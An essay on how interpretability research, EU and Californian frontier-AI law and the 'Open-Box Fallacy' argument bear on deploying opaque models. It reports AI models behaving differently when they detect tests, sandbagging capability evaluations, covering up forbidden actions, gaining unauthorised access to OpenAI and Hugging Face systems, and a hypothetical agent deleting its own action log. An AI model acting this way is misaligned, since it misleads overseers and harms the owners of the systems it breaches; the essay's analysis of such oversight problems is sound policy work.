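In his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set a goal for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He argued that opacity keeps AI out of many high-stakes financial and safety-critical uses, because nobody can fully set the limits of a model's behaviour and a few mistakes could do great harm. He also regarded opacity as a legal obstacle to using AI for some decisions, such as those on mortgage applications, which lenders must be able to explain.

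On 3 December 2026, Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had substantially changed its priorities over the previous year. The team had focused on fully understanding how models work by breaking them into interpretable parts. It now concentrates on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring internal activity for signs of misbehaviour that a model doesn't put into words, and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. It also continues basic research on how models generalise from their training.

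This is a retreat from full understanding, but not necessarily from Amodei's goal. The team's new work is closer to building a smoke alarm, which detects most fires without explaining combustion. Lindsey also sees reason for more urgency, because Claude and other systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know why.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes the team's move from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific safety problems and measuring progress by experiment. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, had already argued that interpretability would not reliably detect a deceptive model but could be one useful safeguard among several.

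In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda cites Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an influence. That model behaved well in tests of misconduct but often wrote that it seemed to be in a test. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal representations associated with being tested, the model misbehaved more often. The researchers learned something important about their test results without a complete explanation of how the model works.

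Nanda's doubts are mainly about the word "reliably". To show that a tool detects most problems, someone needs to know how many it misses. Researchers can plant a problem in a model and see whether auditors find it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that automated auditors did better on such a task when they had the researchers' tool. But problems that arise on their own in training may be harder to find, and nobody has a complete list of them. A regulator that made Amodei's goal a legal standard would have no agreed way to tell whether a company had met it.

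### What the rules for frontier models require

Laws for the most capable models mostly require companies to document, test and report. Under Article 55 of the EU AI Act, providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must evaluate their models, including by trying to provoke harmful behaviour. They must also assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Article 53 also requires technical documentation. The EU's voluntary code of practice mentions transparency into a model's written reasoning, but only as one example of an emerging safeguard.

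California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to release a report with each new frontier model. They must normally tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days.

Neither law makes interpretability a condition of release. A developer can comply without being able to explain why its model produced a particular sentence, as long as it has done the required assessments and disclosed the results.

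The Californian law could still create a need for interpretability. The incidents it covers include a model using deceptive techniques to get around its developer's controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. For example, an agent might delete the log of its own actions, either to hide something or because it misread an instruction to free up disk space. The log would be gone, and the agent's later explanation would be poor evidence. Examining its internal activity might show why it deleted the log, so interpretability could help determine whether the company has an incident to report.

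A law that required developers to understand a model fully before release would currently prohibit every release, because even the best accounts of a model's internals explain only a fraction of its computation, and only on selected prompts. A more realistic rule could require a developer to examine the model's internals for specified problems, such as signs that it distinguished safety tests from ordinary use, and to publish the method and findings. Anthropic's examination of Claude Opus 4.6 shows that a company can do some of this before a release. An independent examiner would need access to the model to confirm the results, because otherwise the developer would choose which successful cases to show.

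### The case for deployment without full understanding

Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026), in *The Open-Box Fallacy*, argue that the decision to use a model should not hinge on whether people understand its internals. They argue that societies have always relied on experts whose thinking nobody can inspect. A hospital lets a surgeon operate without knowing how her brain works, because she has passed examinations and practised under supervision, and because others monitor her results, can sue her and can take away her licence.

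They also point out that understanding a problem doesn't always mean anyone can fix it. In one clinical study they cite, there was a gap of 53 percentage points between how well researchers could detect information about a hazard inside a model and how well the model's answers reflected it.

In place of full understanding, Konrad and colleagues propose six conditions for each use of a model:

- The organisation using it has defined what it may be used for.
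- Someone can check its outputs independently.
- The organisation monitors it after launch.
- A named party is responsible for it.
- Affected people can obtain reasons and appeal.
- Somebody can withdraw it, under rules set in advance.

Failing any one condition blocks the use. If the hiring model met five of the six conditions but nobody had the power to withdraw it, it would score 83% under averaging but zero under this rule. The approach resembles the case for validation in banking, but it adds duties towards the people affected.

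The rule would be demanding in practice. Konrad and colleagues cite a review of 692 AI medical devices approved by the FDA, of which only 62 had documents that included a prospective study of the device's performance after launch. They name no statute that makes knowledge of a model's internals a general condition of use, so they are criticizing a way of thinking more than existing law. Among the rules for banks, the Emirati rule on bought-in models comes closest to such a condition.

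Their argument is strong for uses where people can see and correct mistakes. A company that uses a language model to draft replies to customers can have staff read the replies, count the errors and stop if there are too many. Knowledge of the model's circuits would add little. But the condition about reasons raises the problem of explanation again. The hiring model's stated reasons may be false, and its written reasoning may omit factors that affected its decision. The most defensible reasons would come from running the model repeatedly with one change at a time, as in the safety certificate example. Konrad and colleagues themselves mention counterfactual explanations as a way for people to contest an opaque system's decisions.

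### What tests can miss

The main reply to this argument is that a model may behave differently where nobody has tested it. If a developer runs 10,000 tests that are a random sample of real use and finds no dangerous behaviour, it can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 0.03%. At that rate, ten million uses could still produce up to 3,000 dangerous responses. If real use includes situations unlike the tests, even this limit doesn't hold.

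Statistics of this kind also assume that the model behaves the same way when it is being tested as when it is in use. Konrad and colleagues report evidence against that assumption. In one study, Gemini 2.5 Pro was shown records of tests and of real use. Given one of each, it would correctly identify which was the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Another study found that developers can prompt or train models to deliberately underperform on tests of dangerous abilities. A surgeon might also be more careful during an examination, but examiners have long experience of how much people's behaviour changes afterwards.

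Konrad and colleagues would answer that this is why they require monitoring and the power to withdraw a model. Those safeguards work if the first failures are small enough to learn from. They also apply to a particular use, such as hiring or diagnosis, whereas a frontier model can do damage before anyone has approved it for any use. O'Keefe and Winter (2026), in *Suspicious Minds*, describe how, over several days, OpenAI's internal agents gained unauthorised access to the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They argue that developers should not make models more capable in ways that make them harder to scrutinise.

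In *The Open-Box Fallacy*, Konrad and colleagues accept that looking inside a model is plausibly the most direct way to detect hidden objectives, and that such evidence is necessary where nothing else is as reliable, but they reject it as a universal requirement. Their disagreement with the other side is therefore narrower than the title suggests, and concerns which cases need internal evidence and whether current tools are good enough to decide those cases. A regulator could reasonably leave out internal evidence for a model that drafts customer replies. But if a model can break into computer systems and may recognise when it is being tested, good test results are hard to interpret without some check on whether that recognition changed its behaviour.
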